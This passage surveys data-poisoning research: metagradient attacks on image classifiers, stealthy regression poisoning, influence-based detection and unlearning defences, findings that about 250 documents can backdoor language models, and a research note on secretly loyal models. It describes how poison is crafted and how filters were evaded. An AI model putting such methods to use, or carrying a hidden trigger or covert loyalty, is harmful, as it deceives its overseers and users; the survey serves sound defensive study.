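When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to ordinary training, many of the metagradients were infinite, and the rest generally didn't help. Metagradients can become infinite when small changes grow during training. Where a deep network's loss curves downwards, a training step enlarges differences in the parameters. If every step enlarged a change by 10%, after 1,000 steps it would be about 10⁴¹ times as large, which is too large for a standard 32-bit floating-point number.

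A finite gradient can also be correct but misleading. The function x + 0.01 sin(1,000x) has a slope of 11 at x = 0, but it rises by only about 1 from x = 0 to x = 1. Elsewhere its slope is −9, even though the function rises overall. An attacker changes the poison by small but finite steps, so the slope at one point is useful only if it stays about the same over a step.

Engstrom and colleagues call training "metasmooth" if its result responds to changes in the data in this steady way. To measure this, they choose a random change to the pixels of 1,000 training images and train three models, one on the original data, one on data with the change, and one on data with twice the change. Each parameter counts as +1 if it moves in the same direction from the second model to the third as it did from the first to the second, and −1 if it reverses. The score is the average of these values, weighted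 by each parameter's total movement.

For example, one parameter might go from 2.0 to 2.3 to 2.6, while another goes from 1.0 to 1.3 and back to 1.1. The first has a net change of 0.6 and counts as +1, and the second has a net change of 0.1 and counts as −1. The score is (0.6 − 0.1) ÷ 0.7 = 0.71, out of a maximum of 1. The test needs only three training runs and no metagradients, so an attacker can use it to compare many network designs.

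On ResNet-9, a small image network, two changes were especially important. The first scaled down the final layer's output. The second moved batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, from after each layer's nonlinear function to before it. Making the network wider also helped, and the network used for the poisoning attack had averaging in place of max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch of the image. The smoother versions sometimes had slightly lower accuracy, but metagradients were much more effective at changing their loss.

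These changes are made to the attacker's copy of the network. A real attacker can't choose how the victim trains, so the poison must also work on networks without these changes.

### A new model for every step

For their attack on CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues split the images into 40,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The attacker could replace 1,000 of the training images, or 2.5% of the whole training set (ε ≈ 0.026). Each round had four steps:

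1. Train a new ResNet-9 from random starting parameters on the shuffled data, including the current poison.
2. Measure its loss on a random batch of validation images.
3. Use REPLAY to calculate the metagradient of this loss for all 1,000 poisoning images.
4. Move every value in the poison by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, keeping pixels within the valid range.

The attack also adjusted the labels, which could become mixtures such as 70% cat and 30% dog. After about 800 rounds, the results on the test images were:

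| Training data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 92.0% |
| Poisoned by Gradient Canceling | 91.2% |
| Poisoned by metagradients | 78.1% |

For comparison, a network with a single layer of features reaches 83.3% on clean data.

This method still trains a new model in every round, and REPLAY then repeats the training several times. With k = 10, about 800 rounds take the equivalent of more than 3,000 training runs, not counting the backward calculation. The method saves computation because one metagradient covers all the poisoning points together, here about 3 million pixel values. Koh and colleagues' influence attack had the same advantage, but its gradient relied on the model being at a minimum.

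Gradient Canceling lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.7 points in its original paper but by only 0.8 here, so the large gap between the two attacks needs careful interpretation. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that poisoned images have valid pixel values. That probably explains much of it, because Gradient Canceling may need extreme values to cancel the clean gradient. But clipping removed only about half of the attack's effect on the digits. The network and the amount of poison also differed, and the original version of Gradient Canceling didn't alter labels. Gradient Canceling also used far less computation than the new attack. The experiment shows that 2.5% poison can seriously damage a deep network, but it's weaker evidence that the new attack is seventeen times as effective as the old one.

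### Victims that train differently

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the poison depended on the metasmooth design by adding it to the training data of a standard version of the network. Most of the effect remained: accuracy fell 10.2 points, from 92.8% to 82.6%, compared with 13.9 points for the metasmooth version. The poison also didn't depend on particular starting parameters or a particular data order, since both changed in every round.

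The attacker's setup was still fairly similar to the victim's. The attacker knew the other 39,000 training images, and both networks classified the same ten kinds of object. Engstrom and colleagues didn't report tests on very different networks or against defences. The poisoned images only needed valid pixel values and didn't have to resemble the originals, so a person or a filter might find them.

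TGDA provides some evidence about transfer between types of model, though only on digits. Poison made with the convolutional network lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for logistic regression and 1.5 for the three-layer network, about as much as poison made for those models. Poison made with logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.3 points. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model might therefore do better with a complex surrogate than a simple one, but three small models are too few to establish a rule.

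### Scoring points with metagradients

A metagradient can also estimate the effect of points already in the training set. Each training point gets a weight of 1 in the loss, and one calculation gives the derivative of the final test loss with respect to every weight. Removing a point lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the estimated change in test loss is minus the derivative for that weight.

Unlike the influence formula, this doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum. Suppose the averaging model has eight points at 0 and two poisoning points at 10, starts from θ = 0, and takes two steps of size 0.5. It goes from 0 to 1 to 1.5, short of the true average of 2. Removing poisoning points, while leaving the other points' weights unchanged, has these effects on the final parameter:

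| Method | One poisoning point removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|
| Influence formula | −0.85 | −1.70 |
| Metagradient | −0.70 | −1.40 |
| Repeating the two steps | −0.725 | −1.50 |

The metagradient is more accurate because it describes the two steps that actually took place. But like the influence formula, it doesn't account for how the points in a group interact.

MAGIC, a method from 2025, uses metagradients to attribute the behaviour of a single trained model to its training points. Engstrom and colleagues had used a related calculation to choose training data. They gave every candidate example an adjustable weight in the loss at one late training step, then calculated the metagradient with all the weights at zero. A positive value meant that another copy of the example would probably raise the trained model's loss. They used the signs to add and remove examples, retrained, and repeated.

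On DataComp-small, a competition to select training data from 12.8 million pairs of images and captions, this raised the average score from 0.13 without filtering to 0.22, compared with a previous best of 0.18. The method was less reliable with little data to measure the goal. In an experiment on instruction data for a language model, the target sets had only 57 and 23 examples, and the selection showed signs of overfitting to them. A defender who has seen only a few bad outputs could have the same problem.

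### Poison that looks like noise

Differentiating through training also lets an attacker include the risk of detection in the objective. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, did this for models that predict numbers, such as house prices. Their attacker solves

> maximise over Dp: α × L(θ̂; Dval) − (1 − α) × R

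where Dval is the validation set and R measures how suspicious the poisoning points look. Setting α to 1 gives an attack that ignores detection, and lower values make it stealthier. Because the two terms can differ greatly in size, the attack first rescales them. Otherwise a small change in α could suddenly switch the result from obvious outliers to harmless points.

To calculate R, the attacker takes the line fitted to the clean data and draws two parallel lines, one above it and one below. Each is σ away, where σ is the typical size of the clean errors. R is the poisoning points' loss under the upper line multiplied by their loss under the lower one. For a single point at a distance r from the clean line, this is

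> R = ¼ (r − σ)² (r + σ)²

With σ = 1, a point on the clean line scores 0.25, a point at distance 1 scores 0, and a point at distance 3 scores 16. The risk is therefore lowest about one typical error from the line, where a point looks like ordinary noise but still influences the model. Many such points on the same side can shift the line even if none of them is an outlier.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compute the gradient by working backwards through a shortened training run, whereas REPLAY works through the complete run. They optimise the poison one batch at a time and leave each batch fixed once they start the next. They assume the attacker knows the training data and the victim's model but not its defence.

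They tested linear regression on four datasets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances, and also attacked deep networks. The defences included Sever and TRIM, which repeatedly fits a model and keeps the training points with the lowest loss. At α = 0.1, most defences made predictions worse than using no defence. TRIM, for example, can discard genuine points that lie far from the fitted line and keep poisoned points that lie close to it.

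However, without a defence, stealthier attacks (those with smaller values of α) raised the test error less, so an attacker needs more points to do the same harm. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider large amounts of poison realistic when the data come from sensors, because many devices of the same make may share a security flaw. They also propose a defence called BayesClean, which estimates how uncertain the model's prediction is for each point and rejects points according to where they fall within that range. It improved on earlier defences when the attack was stealthy and there were many poisoning points, and unlike most of them, it doesn't require the poisoning fraction in advance.

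## 2022–2026: Finding the harmful points after training

A defender usually starts from a bad output, such as the label "dog" for a photograph of a bird. Using the trained model and its training data, the defender can estimate how much each training point contributed to that output, remove the points with the highest estimates, and retrain once. If the error disappears and accuracy on other inputs holds up, the removed points probably included enough of the poison to stop the attack. One retrained model isn't proof, because the error can also disappear by chance. MetaPoison's poison for one bird worked on only about half of the models trained on it.

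Most of the attacker's methods also work for the defender. The defender can use the influence formula for removing points, replacing the test loss with A(θ), here the loss on the misclassified input, computed with the wrong label the model chose. Training points that lower A support the error. The defender also has an advantage: they can save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during the actual training run, while an attacker must guess how the victim will train.

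Unlike the attacker, the defender may not know the purpose of the attack. A backdoor causes no errors until someone uses the trigger, so the defender may have no bad output to start from. A bad output may also be an ordinary mistake that no poison caused. The calculation ranks the training points whether or not any are poisoned, so removing the highest-ranked ones may only discard good data.

### Poison with a low training loss

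Koh and Liang could find emails with randomly flipped labels because those labels conflicted with the other emails. The poisoning points in a backdoor or targeted attack tend to reinforce one another, so the model learns them easily and has a very low loss on them. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) showed that influence estimates miss points with such low loss.

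By the chain rule, a point's gradient is the rate at which its loss changes with the model's output, multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with the parameters. In logistic regression, the first rate has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the point's label. It is 0.4 if p = 0.6, but only 0.001 if p = 0.999. Two points that push the parameters in the same direction can therefore have scores that differ by a factor of 400, only because the model fits one better.

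To test this, Hammoudeh and Lowd trained networks to distinguish frogs from airplanes on 10,000 photographs and 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". The networks then classified every new zero as an airplane. Networks trained without the zeros did little better than guess on digits, so the 150 images were responsible. Yet across 30 networks, none of the standard estimators consistently placed the zeros among the five most influential training images, and influence functions gave the highest scores to photographs of frogs.

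Their solution is to divide each gradient by its length before comparing it with others. Their best method, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), does this at several checkpoints. Apart from a constant, the score is

> GAS(z) = sum over checkpoints t of ηₜ × (∇A(θₜ) · ∇ℓ(θₜ; z)) ÷ (‖∇A(θₜ)‖ × ‖∇ℓ(θₜ; z)‖)

where ηₜ is the step size at that checkpoint. The fraction is nearly the same cosine that Geiping and colleagues' attacker maximises when crafting poison, so here the defender is looking for the alignment that the attacker tried to create. In the experiment with zeros, dividing by length improved one measure of ranking quality by up to 25 times, and the five top-ranked images were consistently zeros.

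The new score ignores the length of a point's gradient, so it no longer estimates how much the loss would change if the defender removed that point. It still seems to rank points well. Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the top-ranked images from ordinary, unpoisoned training sets and trained 20 new models each time. At every removal percentage, removing images by normalised score caused at least as many errors on the chosen test image as removing them by original score. Normalising each layer separately often helped further. In one network, the first and last layers had only 0.04% of the parameters but supplied more than half of the gradient's length, so they could outweigh the other layers.

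Hammoudeh and Lowd also address the case where the defender doesn't know which output to investigate. A few poisoning points can change a prediction only if each influences it strongly, whereas an ordinary prediction tends to have many weak influences. Their procedure scores the training set against each test input that worries the defender, and looks for inputs with an unusual number of very influential training points. They report that in experiments on images, speech and text, GAS often found all of the poison without flagging any clean data, and that it also worked against an attacker who optimised the poison to evade it. The defender must still test the attacked input, which for a backdoor means an input containing the trigger.

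### Changing the test image and watching the scores

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024; final journal version, *Delta-Influence*, 2026) tested whether EK-FAC, one of the more accurate ways to approximate influence in large networks, could find poisoned training images from a single affected test image. The experiments used a ResNet-18 and three attacks. BadNet adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels. The frequency trigger does the same with a faint pattern spread over the whole image. Witches' Brew, Geiping and colleagues' attack, leaves the labels unchanged.

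Li and colleagues removed the images that each method flagged, then retrained the network from scratch. They counted a defence as successful if the attack then worked on fewer than 5% of the affected test images. Using EK-FAC scores alone succeeded in only three of six cases on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Their own method, Delta-Influence, also uses EK-FAC, but looks at how the scores change when the defender alters the test image. It has four steps:

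1. Calculate every training point's influence on the affected image with the wrong label that the model gave it.
2. Give the image a random different label and alter it with ordinary operations such as blurring, rotation and colour changes.
3. Calculate all the influences again and subtract the original ones.
4. Repeat this with other labels and alterations, and flag the training points whose influence falls by more than a set amount in nearly every version.

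The poisoning points train the model to associate the trigger with the attacker's label. Changing the label and disturbing the trigger breaks this association, so the poisoning points' influence falls in each altered version. A clean image's influence may also fall in one version, but it is less likely to fall in nearly all of them.

Changing only the test image's label also gives a signal that doesn't fade when the model is very confident about the image. With the usual loss for classifiers, the image's loss under the new label minus its loss under the old one equals the gap between the model's raw scores for the two labels, so the change shows which training points favour the old label over the new one. The label change doesn't correct for the small gradients of well-fitted training points, which was Hammoudeh and Lowd's main concern.

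| Dataset and attack | Poison found by EK-FAC alone | Poison found by Delta-Influence | Poison among images flagged by EK-FAC | Poison among images flagged by Delta-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 100% | 100% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 17.4% | 19.4% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 67.1% | 99.1% | 2.8% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 96.8% | 100% | 0.9% | 2.9% |
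| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 47.2% | 62.4% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNet | 70.0% | 96.9% | 3.2% | 37.3% |

Delta-Influence succeeded in all six cases, but most of the images it flagged were clean. For the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, the percentages imply that it flagged about 3,800 of the 50,000 training images to find 500 poisoned ones, while EK-FAC alone flagged about 17,000. Against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, EK-FAC did worse than random selection, because only 0.8% of the images it flagged were poisoned, compared with 1% of all training images.

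Compared with changing both the label and the image, changing only the label found nearly as much of the poison, and sometimes more, but flagged many more clean images. Changing only the image missed too much, finding 26% of the frequency-trigger poison on CIFAR-10. Starting from a known poisoned training image instead of an affected test image was unreliable. It worked for Witches' Brew on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it found only 8.4% of the poison and the attack still worked.

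On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, both methods stopped all three attacks, but EK-FAC reduced accuracy more. For BadNet, the retrained model reached 68.7% accuracy after EK-FAC and 79.7% after Delta-Influence. Combining the results from ten affected test images raised the accuracy after EK-FAC to 77.8%, so a defender who has seen several bad outputs gains less from Delta-Influence. These attacks altered 10% of the training images, which makes poison easier to find.

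All three attacks predate Delta-Influence, so none was designed to evade it. Li and colleagues also tuned the thresholds for detection accuracy on a validation set. A defender facing an unknown attack may have no labelled examples of poison for this tuning.

### A second filter for text summaries

If many of the flagged points are clean, another option is to use influence only to narrow the search. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) does this for language models that companies fine-tune to summarise documents. The attacker uses no trigger and plants altered summaries in the fine-tuning data so that the model reverses the sentiment of documents, adds toxic language, changes facts, or describes demographic groups in a biased way.

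The defender uses DataInf, a fast approximation to the inverse Hessian, to calculate each training example's average influence on about 1,000 clean documents, then selects the top 20% for further checks. Each check tests for a specific sign of tampering. For example, one compares the sentiment of a document with that of its summary, and another tests whether the document supports the facts in the summary. The defender discards any example that fails a check.

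With 10% of the data poisoned, the top fifth of the influence ranking contained 71% to 86% of the poison, depending on the model and the attack. Of the examples that the checks then flagged, 86% to 96% were poisoned. Thota and Nilizadeh also report that the complete process found 84% to 94% of the poison. This is more than reached the checks, so the figures make sense only if they exclude the poison that the ranking missed. Multiplying them by the shares in the top fifth suggests that the process found about 60% to 80% of all the poison.

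They also tested an attacker who spreads the poison evenly across examples with high, medium and low influence. Reported recall, the share of poison found, fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. The real drop may be larger if this figure again leaves out poison below the top fifth. The attacker didn't optimise the examples against the checks, which look for four known kinds of harm. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's goal might not have the right check.

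A separate test, which needs no training data, makes small changes to a document's opening sentences and measures how often the model then leaves them out of its summary. Poisoned models were more sensitive to these changes than clean ones, and the test flagged them even when the attacker had spread out the influence. The test detects poisoned models but doesn't identify the training examples responsible.

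### Removing the effect of the flagged points

Retraining without the flagged points can take too much computation for a large model. Unlearning methods instead try to remove the points' effect by adjusting the existing model. Li and colleagues compared several on the images that Delta-Influence had flagged. Continuing to train the network on the remaining data removed the attacks about as well as retraining from scratch and kept accuracy high. Methods that deliberately raised the loss on flagged images, or deleted the parameters most involved with them, also removed the attacks but lowered accuracy, because they damaged what the model had learned from the many clean images flagged by mistake. Another method, BadT, did not remove the attacks.

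The good result for continued training is surprising given a 2024 study by Pawelczyk and colleagues, which Li and colleagues cite. In that study, unlearning failed against Witches' Brew even with a complete list of the altered images, and only retraining worked. Success on one network and one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence that a method will remove other poison.

Thota and Nilizadeh used the simplest way of raising the loss, which is to run training backwards on the flagged examples:

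> θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α × (sum of ∇ℓ(θₜ; z) over a batch of flagged examples z)

The step size α is a tenth of the one used in fine-tuning. The procedure takes at most 50 steps and stops early if summary quality on clean documents falls below 95% of its original level. It removed the planted behaviour in 85.3% of cases on average with almost no loss of summary quality, compared with 100% of cases for retraining. Deleting the parts of the network most active on flagged examples took less time but removed the behaviour in only 70% of cases.

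In this comparison, unlearning took 14 minutes and retraining took 18, so the defender saved four minutes but lost a good deal of reliability. Unlearning saves more time with bigger language models, for which Thota and Nilizadeh report about eight minutes for unlearning and several hours for retraining.

### Searching for a trait instead of an output

One bad output can also be a poor guide to what a language model has learned. Influence functions often select training examples that share words with the output, even if those examples didn't cause the behaviour. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single output with a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a trait, such as malice or flattery, and estimates how much each training example pushes the model in that direction. A defender can get the direction from a linear probe (a simple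 classifier trained on the activations) or a sparse autoencoder (a network that separates activations into more interpretable features).

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on data that can make a model broadly malicious, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Concept Influence separated harmful examples from ordinary ones better than standard influence functions. To check the ranking, they retrained the model on selected parts of the data. Training on all the insecure code gave the model a malice score of about 1%, while training on the part with the highest influence scores gave it about 10%.

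They also tested simpler first-order scores that leave out most of the gradient calculation. One of these, Vector Filter, uses a linear probe to find the examples that most strongly activate the trait. The simple scores were over 20 times as fast as standard influence functions and did about as well in many tests. They need only the base model, so a defender can screen data before fine-tuning. When the training data differed greatly from the situations in which the defender tested the model, the simple scores became less accurate, and scores based on full gradients did better.

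In a test on real conversations, a model trained on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter rated safest followed instructions about as well as one trained on all of it, and showed much less harmful behaviour. But the examples in these experiments weren't designed to escape detection, and the defender usually had to choose a trait to look for. Kowal and colleagues report that features found without choosing a trait in advance could identify data that planted a backdoor, which is closer to the problem of detecting an unknown attack.

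### Filtering before training

All of these methods except the fast concept scores need a trained model. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses an argument about influence to filter image-text pairs before training. To first order, the effect of a poisoning set depends on how many examples share the attack pattern and on whether their gradients point in the same direction. An attacker can make each pair look normal, but must keep this combined effect for the attack to work.

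The defender can't calculate the gradients of a model that doesn't exist yet, so TraceGuard looks for indirect signs of repetition and agreement. It uses an existing image and text model to find the ten training images most similar to a given image, then compares their captions with that image's caption. It also measures how often a phrase recurs in the dataset and whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit its neighbours better. In total, six measurements produce five rankings, and each image-caption pair gets one point for every ranking that puts it in the top 10%.

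To decide how much to remove, TraceGuard considers the top part of one ranking at different sizes and chooses the size with the highest value of

> p × (c − 2)

where p is the share of the dataset and c is the average number of points inside that part minus the average outside it. For example, if the top 5% has c = 4 and the top 20% has c = 2.3, the values are 0.10 and 0.06, so it chooses the top 5%. It then uses shared phrases and sudden drops in the measurements to look for a better set.

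Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The competing filter that removed the most poison caught 46.9% of it and removed 23.0% of the clean data. After training on the data TraceGuard had filtered, the attack's success measure was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 cases, though one of those attacks had hardly worked even without a defence. For an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, but the attack worked as well as before. In a separate test, removing all of that attack's poison cut its success rate to 1.55%.

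Attackers who knew how TraceGuard worked could sometimes evade it. One attack normally repeats a phrase in its captions. When the attacker alternated between two wordings, TraceGuard found only 12.7% of the poison, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. Another attacker changed both images and text and got 99% of the poison past the filter, but even with no defence, these changes cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 8%. The second result supports the argument that hiding the combined effect can weaken an attack, though the first shows that an attacker can sometimes hide enough of it and still do harm.

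The filter also removed 5% to 20% of datasets that contained no poison. When Li, Xiao and colleagues tested one attack at different poisoning rates, the filter missed the poison at every rate they tried below 5%.

### How few points may need finding

That weakness matters because an attack on a language model may use a far smaller share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The poisoned documents trained each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and a string of random tokens.

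The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It didn't work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The number of poisoned documents therefore predicted success much better than the poisoning fraction ε did.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

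A likely reason is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so they do little to correct what the model learns about it. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset the additional clean data.

The experiments cover only simple backdoors, and more complex behaviour may need more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that make a model helpful and safe. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and how quickly depended on how they had mixed in the poison. The largest model was also small compared with leading commercial ones.

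Because the number of poisoned documents stays small even when the training set is large, a detection method with a low error rate can still flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training set contains about 260 million documents. A method that wrongly flags one clean document in 10,000 would flag about 26,000 clean documents and at most 250 poisoned ones. Deleting them all would hardly affect the model, but a defender would have to search through them to learn what the attacker wanted.

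However, the defender may not need to find every poisoned document. Since 100 documents were too few for the gibberish attack, removing 150 of the 250 and retraining should have been enough to stop it. The share a defender must find varies greatly between attacks. Removing the frequency trigger requires finding nearly all the poison, whereas Delta-Influence stopped Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 after finding 19.4% of it. Removing the other 80.6% instead left the attack fully effective. Li and colleagues conclude that a few images caused almost all of the attack's effect, but the successful removal also took out thousands of clean images, which may have helped stop the attack.

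### When the harm depends on the training regime

Attacks on general quality may follow different rules. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (September 2026), Halder, Dey and Pehlevan measured how much worse a language model predicts clean text as ε, the poisoned share of the whole training set, rises. Over the range they tested, the harm was roughly proportional to εᵃ, where the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with the model's size and training time.

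The exponent a is 2 in the averaging model. If a share ε of the points is at 10 and the rest are at 0, the average is 10ε and the loss on clean data is 50ε², so cutting the poison to a tenth cuts the harm to a hundredth. Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent is generally 2 whenever the training loss changes smoothly with ε and the clean model sits at a well-defined minimum. The exponents they observed therefore need another explanation.

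They propose one based on rare, extreme examples, and work it out in a linear regression where each example affects only one of many parameters. The learner limits extreme values. A high limit preserves more information from rare clean examples, but also lets poisoning points push harder. If the chance of a clean value above t is t⁻q, the harm under the best limit depends on how much data there is for each parameter:

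| Training regime | Harm proportional to | If q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed, limited number of examples per parameter | ε^(q/(q+2)) | √ε |
| Far more examples than parameters | ε^(2−2/q) | ε |

When examples are scarce, a single poisoning point can dominate the parameter it affects because few clean examples outweigh it. Less poison affects fewer parameters, but it still distorts each of those badly. When examples are plentiful, clean data dilute the poison's effect on every parameter. For q = 2, cutting the poison to a hundredth cuts the harm to a tenth when examples are scarce and to a hundredth when they are plentiful. Simulations matched both predictions and showed a gradual change between the two regimes.

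Halder and colleagues measured performance on clean text, not the success of a backdoor, so their result neither explains nor contradicts that of Souly and colleagues. Their formulas are exact only for their simplified regression. To connect the formulas to language models, they assume that limited training time acts like the limit on extreme values, which they leave to future work to establish. They also caution that the pattern may not continue at very small values of ε, which matter most for backdoors.

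### Keeping a record of the training data

Every method that ranks training points assumes that the defender has all of them. An attacker with access to a company's systems could insert poison without leaving it in the stored dataset, and the defender would then rank only harmless points. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note published in January, argues that AI companies should therefore track all training data in a tamper-proof way. They could then filter the data before training, or keep it to guide audits of the finished model.

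The note is mainly about secret loyalties, in which a model covertly serves a person or group. It argues that these could become catastrophic once AI systems can do AI research as well as human experts. An attacker might be a foreign government, an employee or an AI system. Forethought compares three levels of protection:

| | Audit the trained model | Prevent anyone from swapping the deployed model | Track all training data |
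|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | yes | yes | yes |
| Plan B | yes | yes | no |
| Plan C | yes | no | no |

According to the note, leading companies are probably at Plan C now, where an attacker could replace the deployed model without poisoning any data. The note argues that Plan B will probably be inadequate in the long run, because an audit is unlikely to find a secret password that triggers the behaviour. It still ranks research on Plan B slightly above research on Plan A, in case very capable systems arrive before companies have built the tracking.

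These are arguments and estimates, not experimental results. To test them, Forethought proposes exercises in which one team poisons a model and another tries to detect the poisoning, each adapting to the other's methods. In one exercise, the attacking team gets a copy of the model partway through training and fine-tunes it to be secretly loyal. The team then searches for harmless-looking data whose gradients would move the original model towards the altered copy. This approach combines the target parameters of Koh and colleagues with the gradient matching of Geiping and colleagues.
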